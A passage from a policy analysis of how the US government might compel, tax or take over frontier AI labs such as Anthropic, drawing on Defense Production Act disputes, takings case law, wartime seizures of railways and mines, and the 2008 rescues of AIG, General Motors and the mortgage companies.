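On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The industry association CCIA had made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would take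 the case, because it had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, one designation remains in force and Lin's ruling blocks the other.

Excluding a large lab from government work puts only limited pressure on it. The $200 million contract is worth about five days of Anthropic's payments to SpaceX for computing power. But the threat would be far more serious for a lab that had lost its private customers in a recession and needed military contracts to survive.

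### Orders that the act might support

Hegseth made his threat without saying what he would order Anthropic to do. Rozenshtein argues that the content of the order would largely decide the case. He asks whether the act covers products a company doesn't already make, and whether each demand is for an existing product or a new one.

A demand for priority access to the ordinary version of Claude, which Anthropic wasn't disputing, would be the easiest to defend because the government regularly uses its power to require priority.

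Access without the two contractual limits is harder to classify. The government could argue that Claude has the same weights and abilities under any contract, so only the terms of sale would change. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service and that it sells no unrestricted version. Commerce Department rules normally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, but the department can override them. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favours the government.

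An order to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions would have a much weaker legal basis, because the retrained model looks like a new product. The government could point out that the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But courts have recently expected Congress to use clear language when it grants vast powers. The Supreme Court used this principle, the major questions doctrine, to strike down much of Trump's emergency tariff programme.

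The closest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused to order this because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The Pentagon would have a stronger case, since the FBI relied on an older and more general law than the Pentagon would. Anthropic could add a free-speech claim if judges treated training decisions as editorial choices, but courts haven't settled whether they are.

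The same reasoning makes an order aimed at unemployment harder to justify. An order to build a version of Claude that can't replace accountants would require a new service, unlike an order to sell the existing Claude to the army first, and it would have no obvious military purpose. An order to stop selling certain services wouldn't require a new one, but it would still lack an obvious military purpose.

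A company that disobeys a valid order risks criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expects a lab would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. He notes that a threat can work without reaching court. Other leading labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, which left Anthropic isolated. But Hegseth contradicted himself by calling Claude a security risk while threatening to use a law meant for things the country badly needs.

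### The price of Anthropic

Congress could authorize a takeover by passing a law. The Fifth Amendment would then require that the takeover serve a public use and that the owners receive just compensation. The public use requirement is easy to meet. In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a city take private homes for a development plan that promised jobs and tax revenue, so saving jobs would very likely qualify.

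The price would be a much bigger problem. Compensation is normally fair market value, what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The owners receive the value of what they lose, even if the government has no use for it. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026). The table uses that value to estimate what the government would owe in different circumstances. The 25 percent premium reflects the extra amount buyers often pay for control of a whole company.

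| Purchase | Calculation | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| All shares at the first-day price | $1.75 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| All shares with a 25 percent premium | $1.75 trillion × 1.25 | $2.19 trillion |
| All shares after a 15 percent market fall | $1.75 trillion × 0.85 | $1.49 trillion |
| Half the shares at the first-day price | $1.75 trillion × 0.5 | $875 billion |

The first-day price is about a third of annual federal revenue and nearly four times the first-year budget cost of a 10 percent fall in wages. Subsidies under Title III of the Defense Production Act would cover little of that price. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for all its work under the act in fiscal year 2027, which would buy less than 2 percent of Anthropic.

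The government would also pay what the lab was worth before the takeover. If resignations and disruption then destroyed 30 percent of that value, taxpayers, not the former owners, would bear the $525 billion loss.

Binding orders usually cost the government much less than a takeover. When a regulation reduces a property's value without taking it, courts consider the size of the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, following *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). Owners often lose such cases. If Congress banned the use of AI for certain jobs, the value of Anthropic's shares might fall by hundreds of billions of dollars without the government owing anything.

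### Shares that fall because of the threat

Fear of a takeover lowers a lab's share price, so a government could try to frighten the market and then buy the company cheaply. In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), a dispute over land for a dam, the Supreme Court wrote that once the government has committed itself to a project, a court setting compensation must ignore any loss of value caused by the expected taking.

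Suppose Anthropic's value falls 40 percent, from $1.75 trillion to $1.05 trillion, between the first serious threat of a takeover and the takeover itself. Over the same period, comparable companies that face no threat fall 15 percent. Without the threat, Anthropic would probably have fallen by about 15 percent too, to $1.49 trillion. The government should pay that amount, because paying the market price would leave the owners about $440 billion short.

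The calculation depends on finding suitable companies to compare with Anthropic. Shares in other labs might fall because investors expect the government to take them over next, and shares in cloud companies might fall because their contracts with Anthropic are at risk. Using either group would overstate the general decline and make the compensation too small. The government could also argue that Anthropic had special problems, such as its debts, that would have lowered its value anyway.

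The date from which a court starts counting losses could matter even more. A president's offhand remark about nationalization can move share prices but probably doesn't commit the government to a takeover. If the shares lost 10 percent after such remarks and the court counted only losses after Congress passed a law, the owners would lose $175 billion without compensation. Repeated vague threats might therefore save the government more money than a formal announcement.

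### A tax payable in shares

Senator Sanders's proposal would avoid paying compensation by calling the transfer of shares a tax. The government doesn't have to compensate people for taxes. The Supreme Court has repeatedly distinguished taxation from taking property, though in *Brushaber v. Union Pacific Railroad* (1916) it left open the possibility that a tax could be so arbitrary that it amounted to confiscation.

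The most troublesome precedent for a stock tax is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). Under a farm programme meant to support prices, the government required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop, 47 percent in one season. The Court held that this was a taking, even though the growers kept a claim to some of the proceeds. Shareholders could argue that a demand for half a company's stock is no different.

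Supporters of the tax could reply that the company would issue new shares, so no shareholder would have to give up existing shares. Economically, this makes little difference. If a company with 100 shares worth $10 each gives the government 100 new ones for nothing, each share is then worth about $5. But it might matter legally, because courts usually protect owners less against a fall in value than against losing the property itself.

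The Constitution also requires direct taxes, including taxes on property but not taxes on income, to be divided among the states by population. This would make a direct tax on AI companies practically impossible, because California has about 12 percent of the population and its residents could pay only about 12 percent of the tax, however many of the companies were based there.

Congress might instead describe the levy as an excise on doing business as a corporation, a kind of tax the Court upheld in *Flint v. Stone Tracy Co.* (1911). But that tax was measured by income, and a claim on half a company's stock looks more like a tax on the company's value. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Court upheld a tax on some undistributed foreign profits but declined to decide whether Congress could tax wealth or property holdings without dividing the tax among the states.

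A tax on every company above a certain size, payable in cash or shares, would have the best chance of surviving a court challenge. A demand for voting shares from a short list of AI companies would be much less likely to survive, because the government would be acquiring control along with revenue. If a court ruled that the demand was a taking, the government would owe about $875 billion for half of Anthropic at its first-day value, and the public fund would start with little or no net gain.

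### What S. 2938 would authorize

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. Under the bill, the energy secretary would run a testing programme for advanced AI. The programme would also develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise.

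This clause authorizes planning, but it would not let the secretary buy shares, replace a lab's managers or take possession of its offices. It also provides no money for compensation. Congress would need to pass another law to carry out any nationalization the secretary proposed. A president who seized a lab under S. 2938 would probably be in a weaker position than one who acted without it, because Congress would have asked for options and kept the decision for itself.

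Other parts of the bill would have a more immediate effect. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to join the programme and hand over code, training data and weights if the secretary asked for them. They couldn't release such a model without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

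A lab forced to give the government access to its model weights could claim compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, but that a company has no claim if it submits data in exchange for permission to sell a pesticide, knowing how the government may use the data. Officials could argue that approving a model is like granting that permission. The lab could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins in which the Court refused to treat the ordinary right to sell produce as a special government benefit. The lab's claim would be stronger if officials used the weights to provide a competing service than if they only tested them for dangers.

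The bill's definition of an adverse AI incident includes significant erosion of "healthy labor markets", and the secretary's plan for Congress would have to assess threats to them. But the nationalization clause applies only to superintelligence, so mass unemployment caused by less capable models wouldn't trigger it. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

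## Wartime takeovers of railways, factories and mines

S. 2938 would only direct officials to study nationalization, but American presidents have taken over private companies dozens of times, mostly during wars. Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills is the best-known case because he lost in court, but he had already seized railways and coal mines.

A wartime takeover begins when the president publicly names an emergency. The company's managers often stay in their jobs and follow government instructions. The owners keep their shares and expect to get the business back, so instead of buying it, the government pays them for its use or lets them keep the profits. In the terms used for labs, this is closer to conservatorship than to full nationalization.

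### The railways from 1917 to 1920

During the First World War, 441 corporations owned about 260,000 miles of American railway. By late 1915, a sixth of the track belonged to insolvent companies. Most of the munitions the Allies bought from American factories went through a few Atlantic ports, which couldn't load ships fast enough. Thousands of full freight cars waited near the docks, and shippers elsewhere ran short of cars.

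When the United States entered the war in April 1917, five railway executives formed the Railroads' War Board to coordinate the companies voluntarily. Antitrust law limited how far rivals could cooperate, and some companies kept competing for traffic. Government departments worsened congestion because each demanded priority for its own shipments. In the severe winter that followed, service "virtually ceased", according to the encyclopedia entry *Railroad Control Act*.

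In December the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, recommended federal control, and President Wilson took possession of the railways on 28 December. Unlike Truman in 1952, he had clear authority from Congress, because a 1916 army funding law let the president take over transport systems in wartime. He put his treasury secretary and son-in-law, William McAdoo, in charge of a new US Railroad Administration. According to Financial History (2024), McAdoo filled its senior posts with experienced railway managers but told them to stop favouring their own companies.

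The Railroad Administration ran the railroads as one system. It cut more than 250 passenger trains in the East to make room for freight, and pooled cars, terminals and repair shops. It gave coal trains priority and sent empty boxcars to the wheat regions. The administration also ordered more than 100,000 cars and 1,930 locomotives, built to standard designs, for $380 million.

The U.S. Congress set the owners' compensation in the Federal Control Act of March 1918. Each railway could receive up to its average annual operating income for the three years to June 1917. If a railway had averaged $10 million a year and earned only $7 million under federal control, the government made up the other $3 million. If it earned $12 million, the government kept the extra $2 million. An owner who thought the offer too low could accept most of it and dispute the amount before a board of referees, and then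 in court. The government also promised to return each railway in "substantially as good repair" as when it took control.

This formula would give the owners of a loss-making lab nothing. But the act let the president agree on a different sum where past earnings were plainly an unfair measure, for example because recent investment hadn't yet raised a railway's income. Most frontier labs could make that argument. The two sides would then have to negotiate over forecasts of future profit, which could easily differ by hundreds of billions of dollars.

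### What federal control did to wages, rates and costs

McAdoo raised railway wages in May 1918, with the largest percentage increases for the lowest-paid workers, and backdated the raise to January. He increased freight rates by about a quarter, but only from June. The Federal Control Act let the president set rates without waiting for the commission's approval, so regulators didn't cause the delay. In 1919 the administration refused another general rate increase although its costs were still rising. Over 26 months, federal control cost the Treasury more than $1 billion, over twice the $500 million fund Congress had provided at the start.

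That loss is poor evidence that government managers ran the railways badly. Consumer prices rose by about 18 percent in 1918, so private managers would also have faced higher fuel bills and demands for better pay. Labour costs had started rising before the takeover, when Congress set an eight-hour day for railway workers in 1916 to prevent a strike. In the summer of 1920, a few months after the owners got the railways back, a federal labour board raised wages by about a fifth, and the commission let eastern railways increase freight rates by 40 percent.

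The government, however, chose when to raise rates. By keeping them low while costs rose, it made taxpayers cover part of the cost of moving freight, so much of the $1 billion went to shippers and their customers as cheaper transport. A government that ran a lab would be similarly tempted to sell the lab's services cheaply and let the Treasury cover the loss.

The benefits of federal control are also hard to isolate. Congestion eased during 1918, and pooling cars and terminals probably helped, but so might the end of winter. Federal control also freed the railways from antitrust rules, according to Financial History, so Congress might have achieved some of the improvement by relaxing those rules without taking control of the companies.

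Ending federal control was harder than Congress had expected. The Federal Control Act let the government keep the railways for up to 21 months after the president proclaimed that the countries had exchanged ratifications of a peace treaty. The Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, so the 21 months never began. Railway unions wanted public control to continue, but Wilson and most of the public did not. After hearings that lasted through 1919, Congress passed a separate law that returned the railways to their owners on 1 March 1920. The law also gave the companies temporary financial guarantees and the Interstate Commerce Commission more power over their rates, mergers and line closures.

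### Montgomery Ward and the labour seizures

During the Second World War, the US government seized companies in labour disputes more than four dozen times, according to *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020). Most of the companies made war materials. The National War Labor Board, a federal agency, set terms when an employer and a union couldn't agree, but it had no direct way to enforce them. If the employer refused the terms, the workers might strike. The president could then seize the plant, put the board's terms into effect and appeal to the workers to return. The managers and workers already knew how to make the product, so officials didn't need to.

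The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 allowed the government to seize any plant, mine or facility that produced things the war effort required or could use. It was much less obvious whether the Act covered a department-store company.

Montgomery Ward sold clothes, tools and farm supplies by mail and through 600 stores. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, hated unions and Roosevelt's New Deal. He accepted a union agreement at the company's Chicago warehouse in 1942 only after Roosevelt personally ordered him to. A year later he refused to renew it, and the workers struck in April 1944.

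Roosevelt ordered the seizure on 25 April. Avery wouldn't cooperate, so Attorney General Francis Biddle had soldiers carry him out of his office two days later, and newspapers across the country printed the photograph. About 60 percent of Americans polled by Gallup said the seizure was a mistake. The government gave the company back within two weeks, and Avery had continued to manage most of its affairs by telephone in the meantime.

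In December another strike broke out, and the government seized Montgomery Ward's operations in nine cities. Roosevelt wrote that the company had "a responsibility to our fighting men" in his *Statement on the Seizure of Montgomery Ward Co. Properties*. A district court ruled against the government, but a divided appeals court reversed that decision because it read "production" to include handling and transporting goods. The government returned the properties to Avery's control in October 1945, before the Supreme Court could decide. The justices then ordered the lower court to dismiss the case as moot, so there was no final ruling on whether the seizure was legal.

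Montgomery Ward had called itself essential to the war to get priority access to scarce goods. As part of the government's case, Biddle argued that the company couldn't deny this once the claim became inconvenient. A lab that asks for priority access to electricity or chips because of its importance to the country would give a future government the same argument.

Biddle also claimed that the president had constitutional power to protect "a healthy, orderly, and stable civilian economy" during a war. That reasoning could appeal to a president facing mass unemployment. But it depended on the country being at war, and Truman's lawyers lost the steel case using much of the same reasoning.

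### The coal seizure of 1946

The United Mine Workers began a national strike on 1 April 1946. The union wanted a welfare fund and safety rules as well as higher pay. Power companies cut supply across much of the East, and steel production fell below a tenth of capacity (Brinley 1967, *Government and Labor*). Truman seized the mines on 21 May. The 1943 act still allowed this because he had not yet declared the end of hostilities.

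Seizing the mines did not by itself restart coal production. On 27 May only 227 of the 4,109 seized mines were working, because the miners would not return without a contract. The same problem had arisen on the railways that month, when workers went on strike six days after Truman seized the lines. The railway unions gave in only as he was asking Congress for power to draft strikers into the army.

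On 29 May Interior Secretary Julius Krug signed a contract with the union's president, John L. Lewis. The Krug–Lewis agreement gave miners another $1.85 a day, put five cents per ton of coal into a welfare and retirement fund, and required a federal safety code. The government let owners charge about 40 cents more per ton to help cover the cost, so coal customers paid for much of the settlement.

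Krug chose Vice Admiral Ben Moreell of the navy to oversee production, but the owners kept running their mines. A company could get its mines back by signing a contract with the union on the same terms. Few companies did, and many objected to the safety provisions. Lewis later told senators that the owners were happy with the seizure because they had made record profits in 1946. Lewis was not a neutral witness, but owners who keep their profits under government control do have less reason to press for its end.

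In November Lewis tried to end the contract. Krug proposed that the union and the owners negotiate while the government ran the mines for up to two more months, according to the Truman Library (1946). The miners walked out instead, despite a court order. A judge fined the union $3.5 million and Lewis $10,000 for contempt, and Lewis sent the miners back after 17 days. In March 1947 the Supreme Court held that the miners were government employees during the seizure, so a law that restricted court orders against strikes didn't protect them. The Court cut the union's fine to $700,000, provided that Lewis withdrew his notice ending the contract.

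Miners gained better terms from the government than the owners had offered, but lost much of their freedom to strike. Lab employees might lose that freedom too if a takeover made them government employees, though they could still resign.

### The explosion at Centralia

On 25 March 1947, coal dust exploded in the Centralia Coal Company's No. 5 mine in Illinois, killing 111 of the 142 men underground. Investigators from the federal Bureau of Mines concluded that a badly prepared explosive charge had ignited the dust. Their account appears in the United States Mine Rescue Association's *Centralia No. 5 Mine Explosion*.

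Mine operators can keep coal dust from burning by covering it with rock dust, usually powdered limestone, which is a standard precaution. At Centralia the rock dust stopped 500 to 1,000 feet short of where men were cutting coal. The explosion died out when it reached the treated passages, so rock dust closer to the cutting would probably have contained it much earlier. The dust and the blasting methods violated both Illinois law and the federal code under which the government was operating the mine.

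Many people had known of the danger. The state mine inspector, Driscoll Scanlan, had repeatedly called for rock-dusting in letters and reports, according to the Illinois Times. About a year before the explosion, miners wrote to Governor Dwight Green asking him "to please save our lives" by making the state mining department enforce the law. An investigating committee told Green that the complaint sounded worse than it was. Federal inspectors found serious violations twice in the six months before the explosion, the second time five days before it, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2015). The company had the inspectors' findings and said afterwards that it had been working on their recommendations.

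Past Daily's *April 3, 1947* reproduces testimony in which Lewis said that a report on the mine's dust and poor ventilation had reached Krug in November. Lewis admitted that he had known about Centralia too, and said the November walkout had at least kept miners out of danger for 17 days.

Lawyers, Guns & Money blames weak federal enforcement powers. This is right about the inspectors but not about Krug. Before the seizure, the Bureau of Mines could inspect a mine but couldn't make the owner follow its recommendations. The agreement and the safety code, which Wieck (1947), in *The Miners' Case and the Public Interest*, reprints, changed that for as long as the government held the mines:

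- **Federal inspectors** reported violations to the mine's manager and, if he didn't correct them promptly, to Washington. They could report a serious and imminent danger by telephone, but they couldn't close the mine.
- **The local union's safety committee** could require the manager to remove miners from an area that it believed was in immediate danger. The Coal Mines Administrator could cancel this authority if he thought the committee was misusing it.
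- **The Coal Mines Administrator**, who answered to Krug, had sole responsibility for enforcing the code. He could replace a manager over any violation, and he had to order miners out of an area in imminent danger.

The mine's managers could also have stopped work at any time, and the state had its own law to enforce. But Krug's department had clear power over the mine and a federal code that the mine was breaking.

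According to Lewis, Krug defended himself by saying that the inspector had never described the danger as imminent. Under the code, that would explain why nobody ordered an immediate evacuation, but not why the violations remained four months later, because the agreement required the administrator to have every violation corrected "with all reasonable dispatch".

Strict enforcement would have disrupted the whole industry. According to figures from Lewis printed in the Wilmington Morning Star (1947), federal inspectors made 3,345 inspections in 1946 and found only two mines that fully complied with the code. The government had seized the mines to keep coal moving, so the officials responsible for safety also had a strong reason not to close mines.

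They may have overestimated how much closing mines would reduce coal production. After the explosion Krug shut 518 mines as unsafe, and the union stopped work for a period of mourning. Production recovered slowly at first, but by late April government lawyers were telling a court that it had been about normal since the 14th. This suggests that closing Centralia alone would have reduced the country's coal production very little. It doesn't prove that Krug could have closed hundreds of mines in November without harm, because some of the closed mines may have been small or easy to repair.

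The hazard existed before federal control, since the miners wrote to Green before Truman seized the mines. An official told the Wilmington Morning Star that deaths in the mines had declined under government control. Even if that is true, officials had taken on a power the Bureau of Mines had never had, and they didn't use it in time at one of the mines that most needed it.

The government's control of the mines ended on 30 June 1947, when its power to seize them expired. Federal inspectors gained authority to close dangerous mines only in 1952, after another explosion in Illinois killed 119 men, according to the Southeast Missourian's *A closer look* (2006).

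### Railways, mines and labs compared

| | Railways and coal mines | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Track, trains and shafts, which are hard to move or copy | Weights, which are easy to copy, and computers that often belong to other companies |
| Skills | Established trades with many trained workers | Partly unwritten knowledge held by a small number of researchers |
| Speed of change | Equipment stays useful for decades | A model can fall behind within months |
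| Foreign substitutes | None for American railways, and few for American coal in 1946 | Foreign and open models, which customers can start using quickly |
| Return to owners | Owners get back much the same property | Owners may get back an outdated model, while the government keeps a copy |

The similarities are strongest in a financial collapse. Like the railways in 1917, a failing lab might have debts it couldn't pay and customers who needed its service to continue. The government could keep the managers, pay the electricity and cloud bills, and return the company when its finances recovered. It might also combine several labs' computing power, much as McAdoo combined freight cars. This could be harder than it was with freight cars, which could run on almost any American line, because software written for one company's AI chips may need considerable work before it runs on another's.

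A takeover to protect jobs would have almost the opposite purpose to the wartime ones. Wilson wanted more freight to move and Truman wanted more coal, and the owners wanted that too, even when they disagreed with the government about wages. If officials took over a lab to slow the replacement of workers, they would be asking its managers to sell less of their main product. Avery's telephone calls show how much a hostile executive can still do after soldiers remove him from the building. Officials could replace uncooperative managers, but they would then lose the main advantage of a wartime takeover, keeping the business in the hands of people who understand it.

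Researchers might also respond differently from the miners, who wanted to dig coal on better terms and returned once they had a contract. A researcher who objected to government control itself might not return for higher pay. The government would also have less time to win staff over, because a confiscated model would already be losing its lead after six weeks, while a mine left idle that long still has its coal.

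A shipper in Ohio had no foreign railway to use in 1918, so the Railroad Administration could cancel trains and raise rates without losing traffic abroad. If a government-run AI lab cut service or raised prices, its customers could switch to foreign or open models.

The promise to return property in good repair would be difficult to apply to a lab. Inspectors can compare a railway's track and engines with their condition on the day of the takeover. Federal control of the railways lasted 26 months. If a lab got back the same weights and computers after that long, and its rivals had released several better models in the meantime, it would have lost most of its value. A fair law would have to compare the lab's competitive position before and after the takeover, and pay the owners for any decline that government control had caused.

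It would also need a clear end date. The railways' deadline failed because it depended on a treaty, and a jobs emergency might never end if AI had permanently replaced the workers. A law that kept a lab under government control until employment recovered could amount to nationalization that no one had voted for. A fixed date that only a new act of Congress could extend would be safer.

These cases are too narrow to show that governments usually give companies back. They are mostly American seizures under laws that Congress wrote as temporary measures, and many lasted only as long as a single labour dispute. Britain also controlled its coal mines and railways during the Second World War, but a newly elected Labour government nationalized the mines in 1947 and the railways in 1948. The American atomic bomb programme also stayed in public hands after the war, under the new Atomic Energy Commission,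 although the government had funded it from the start. If voters wanted public ownership of AI for peacetime reasons, as British voters had for coal, the government might keep the labs after the emergency ended.

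## Takeovers of failing companies in financial crises

Britain nationalized its mines because voters wanted public ownership, but a government can also take control of a company it never wanted to own. In a rescue takeover, the government gains control because the company needs money that private lenders won't provide. The owners usually consent because the alternative is bankruptcy, and the government can demand most of the company in return for a loan. The owners of a healthy AI lab could refuse a low price and claim just compensation in court, but they would have little to claim if the lab were days from bankruptcy.

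The United States carried out three very large rescues in 2008 and 2009, of the insurer AIG, the carmaker General Motors, and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The government sold its shares in AIG and General Motors within five years, but it still controls the mortgage companies eighteen years later.

### AIG, General Motors and the mortgage companies

AIG had sold banks contracts that worked like insurance on mortgage securities. As those securities lost value in 2008, the banks demanded more cash as collateral than AIG had. Officials concluded that AIG would go bankrupt by 16 September and that its failure would cripple the world economy, according to Quimbee's case summary of *Starr International Co. v. United States*. On 16 September they approved an $85 billion loan. AIG's board accepted the terms, which required the company to pay 12 percent interest and give up 79.9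 percent of its equity. Officials also made AIG replace its chief executive.

Support for AIG grew to about $182 billion. The US Treasury sold its last AIG shares in December 2012 and reported a combined gain of $22.7 billion for itself and the Federal Reserve. The gain was about 12 percent of the commitment over four years, not adjusted for the risk that AIG might never have recovered. Much of the money had passed through AIG to its creditors, including Goldman Sachs, Société Générale and other banks, which received the full value of their contracts.

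General Motors ran out of cash as car sales collapsed. The Senate blocked a rescue bill in December 2008, so President Bush lent the company money from a fund that Congress had created for banks. In March 2009 the Obama administration rejected the company's recovery plan and forced out its chief executive. General Motors filed for bankruptcy on 1 June. Within six weeks, a new company financed by the government had bought its best factories and brands and left most of its debts behind. The Treasury received about 61 percent of the new company. Bondholders, who had lent about $27 billion, received 10 percent and warrants to buy more shares.

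Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages, package them into securities and guarantee the payments to investors. In July 2008 Congress created the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) with power to take control of them, and the agency did so in September. The US Treasury promised to cover the shortfall if either company's debts exceeded its assets. The Treasury received preferred shares with a 10 percent annual dividend and warrants to buy 79.9 percent of the ordinary shares for almost nothing, according to its *Note 7. Investments in Government-Sponsored Enterprises* (2026).

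| | AIG | General Motors | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Demands for collateral | Collapse in car sales | Mortgage losses |
| Public money | About $182 billion committed | About $50 billion | $191.5 billion drawn |
| Government's stake | 79.9 percent at first | About 61 percent | Preferred shares, and warrants for 79.9 percent |
| Control | New chief executive, majority of votes | New chief executive and directors, few votes on other matters | FHFA has the powers of the board and shareholders |
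| Exit | December 2012 | December 2013 | None yet |
| Result for taxpayers | Gain of $22.7 billion | Loss of about $11 billion | More received than paid, but still liable for future losses |

AIG's rescue isn't necessarily a better model for a lab than General Motors', even though taxpayers lost money only on General Motors. The government protected AIG's creditors completely, while General Motors' creditors had to share the loss in its bankruptcy. A lab's creditors would mostly be much richer companies, which would have less need of protection.

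A president would also find it harder to repeat these rescues now. A 2010 law stopped the Federal Reserve from creating an emergency lending programme for a single failing company, the bank rescue fund that financed General Motors has closed, and FHFA's powers don't extend to technology companies. A large rescue of a lab would therefore probably need a new act of Congress.

### What shareholders won in court

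Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, was run by AIG's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, and sued over the government's 79.9 percent stake. In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. The United States* (2015), the US Court of Federal Claims agreed that the law let the Federal Reserve charge interest on its loan to AIG but not demand equity. The court still awarded no damages, because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan and shareholders were no worse off with a fifth of the surviving company.

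An appeals court then threw out the shareholders' claim because it belonged to AIG itself (Justia, *Starr International Co. v. United States*, 2017). AIG's board had decided not to sue. The court did not decide whether the Federal Reserve had acted illegally, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2018.

The same reasoning would leave shareholders of a bankrupt lab with almost nothing, however much the lab had once been worth. They would have a better claim if the government had caused the bankruptcy, for instance by threatening a takeover until investors withdrew.

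Shareholders of the mortgage companies did a little better. In 2012, as the housing market recovered, the Treasury and FHFA replaced the 10 percent dividend with a claim on nearly all the companies' profits. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court held that FHFA had the authority to agree to this "profit sweep". But in 2023 a jury found that the sweep had violated the shareholders' reasonable expectations under their contracts and awarded them $612.4 million, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). Interest brought the judgment to $812 million. An appeals court upheld it in July 2026, after the shareholders' lawyers argued that *Collins* had settled only whether FHFA could adopt the sweep, as their firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, recounts in *BSF novel theory delivers $812m win*.

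The judgment is less than 0.3 percent of the dividends the companies had paid the Treasury. Damages that small would hardly deter a government from changing the terms of a rescue after the company recovered.

### Conservatorships without an end date

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac drew $191.5 billion from the Treasury, according to PolicyRisk's *Fannie Mae & Freddie Mac in Conservatorship*. They had paid it just over $301 billion when the Congressional Research Service's *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in Conservatorship* was published. The payments didn't reduce what they owed, because their agreements with the Treasury treated the payments as dividends, not repayments. Since 2021 the companies have kept their profits to rebuild their reserves, but the Treasury's claim on them grows by the same amount. By September 2025 the claim had reached $360.3 billion. The Treasury valued its shares and warrants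 in the companies at $374.5 billion.

Fannie Mae is no longer a failing company. Its assets exceeded its debts by $116.5 billion in June 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Even so, its directors owe their duties only to FHFA, whose director, Bill Pulte, chairs the board.

In June 2026, President Trump was still considering a sale of shares in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and Pulte was due to become acting director of national intelligence that month (Wolak (2026), *Trump says Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac IPO still on the table*). In October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he imagined "tackling the ownership structure" in the next year or the year after (Mueller (2026), *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). The privatization effort had fallen apart by mid-November, according to *How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus (2026)).

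AIG and General Motors could operate without the government once they had recovered, so the Treasury only had to find buyers for its shares. Investors in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's mortgage securities, however, rely on the government's backing, and Congress has never decided whether to keep that backing after a sale. The Treasury is still committed to providing the two companies with up to $254.1 billion more if they need it. A lab would be in a similar position if its cloud suppliers would serve it only with a federal guarantee, and officials could then say for years that it wasn't ready to leave government control.

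### Political use of state-owned finance

Long government ownership gives politicians time to use a company for their own purposes. The best evidence comes from banks, where economists can compare thousands of similar decisions by state and private owners.

Paola Sapienza's *The Effects of Government Ownership on Bank Lending* (2004) studied individual loans to Italian companies in the first half of the 1990s. Because state-owned and private banks might have different kinds of customers, she compared companies with the same credit score, including some that borrowed from both kinds of bank. State-owned banks charged on average 0.44 percentage points less interest than private banks, which would save a company $44,000 a year on a $10 million loan.

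Italian state banks gave bigger discounts on loans in places where the party affiliated with the bank's leadership was strong. This is fairly good evidence of political capture, because a plan to help poor regions wouldn't explain the pattern. Cheap loans could be good public policy, and the banks did favour the poorer south, but they also favoured large companies, which usually need less help.

Serdar Dinç's *Politicians and Banks* (2005) tested whether elections affect how much state-owned banks lend. Lending might rise before an election simply because the economy is growing, so Dinç compared state-owned banks with private ones in the same countries during the 1990s. In emerging markets, state-owned banks increased their lending in election years by about 11 percent of their loan portfolios, relative to private banks.

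Both studies may overstate the danger in the United States. Italian parties openly divided bank posts among themselves at the time, and Dinç's result comes from countries with weaker checks on politicians. The American rescues produced milder examples. The Treasury promised not to manage General Motors day to day, but in 2009 Congressman Barney Frank, whose committee oversaw the bailout fund, persuaded the company to postpone closing a parts warehouse in his district.

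FHFA has changed the mortgage companies' policies much more openly. It cut their affordable-housing and fair-lending requirements for 2026 to 2028 by administrative action, according to Legis1's summary of a congressional report. An elected administration may legitimately change housing policy, so this alone isn't political capture. But Congress didn't have to vote on the change, because the government already controlled both companies.

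A government-owned lab would make many decisions that resemble a bank's lending decisions. It could give one company a discount or move another up the queue for computing power, and outsiders would struggle to prove favouritism in any single case. One safeguard would be to require the lab to publish its prices and waiting times by customer. Researchers could then use Sapienza's method to check whether similar customers got better terms in politically important states.

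### What OpenAI and Anthropic could fail to pay

Rescue takeovers are mainly a possibility for labs that depend on outside investors, unlike Google DeepMind, which belongs to a very profitable parent company. OpenAI had operating losses of $9.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $12.3 billion in the second, when its revenue was $6.7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Those losses include pay in shares, which doesn't use cash. OpenAI can continue as long as investors keep financing the rest of the losses.

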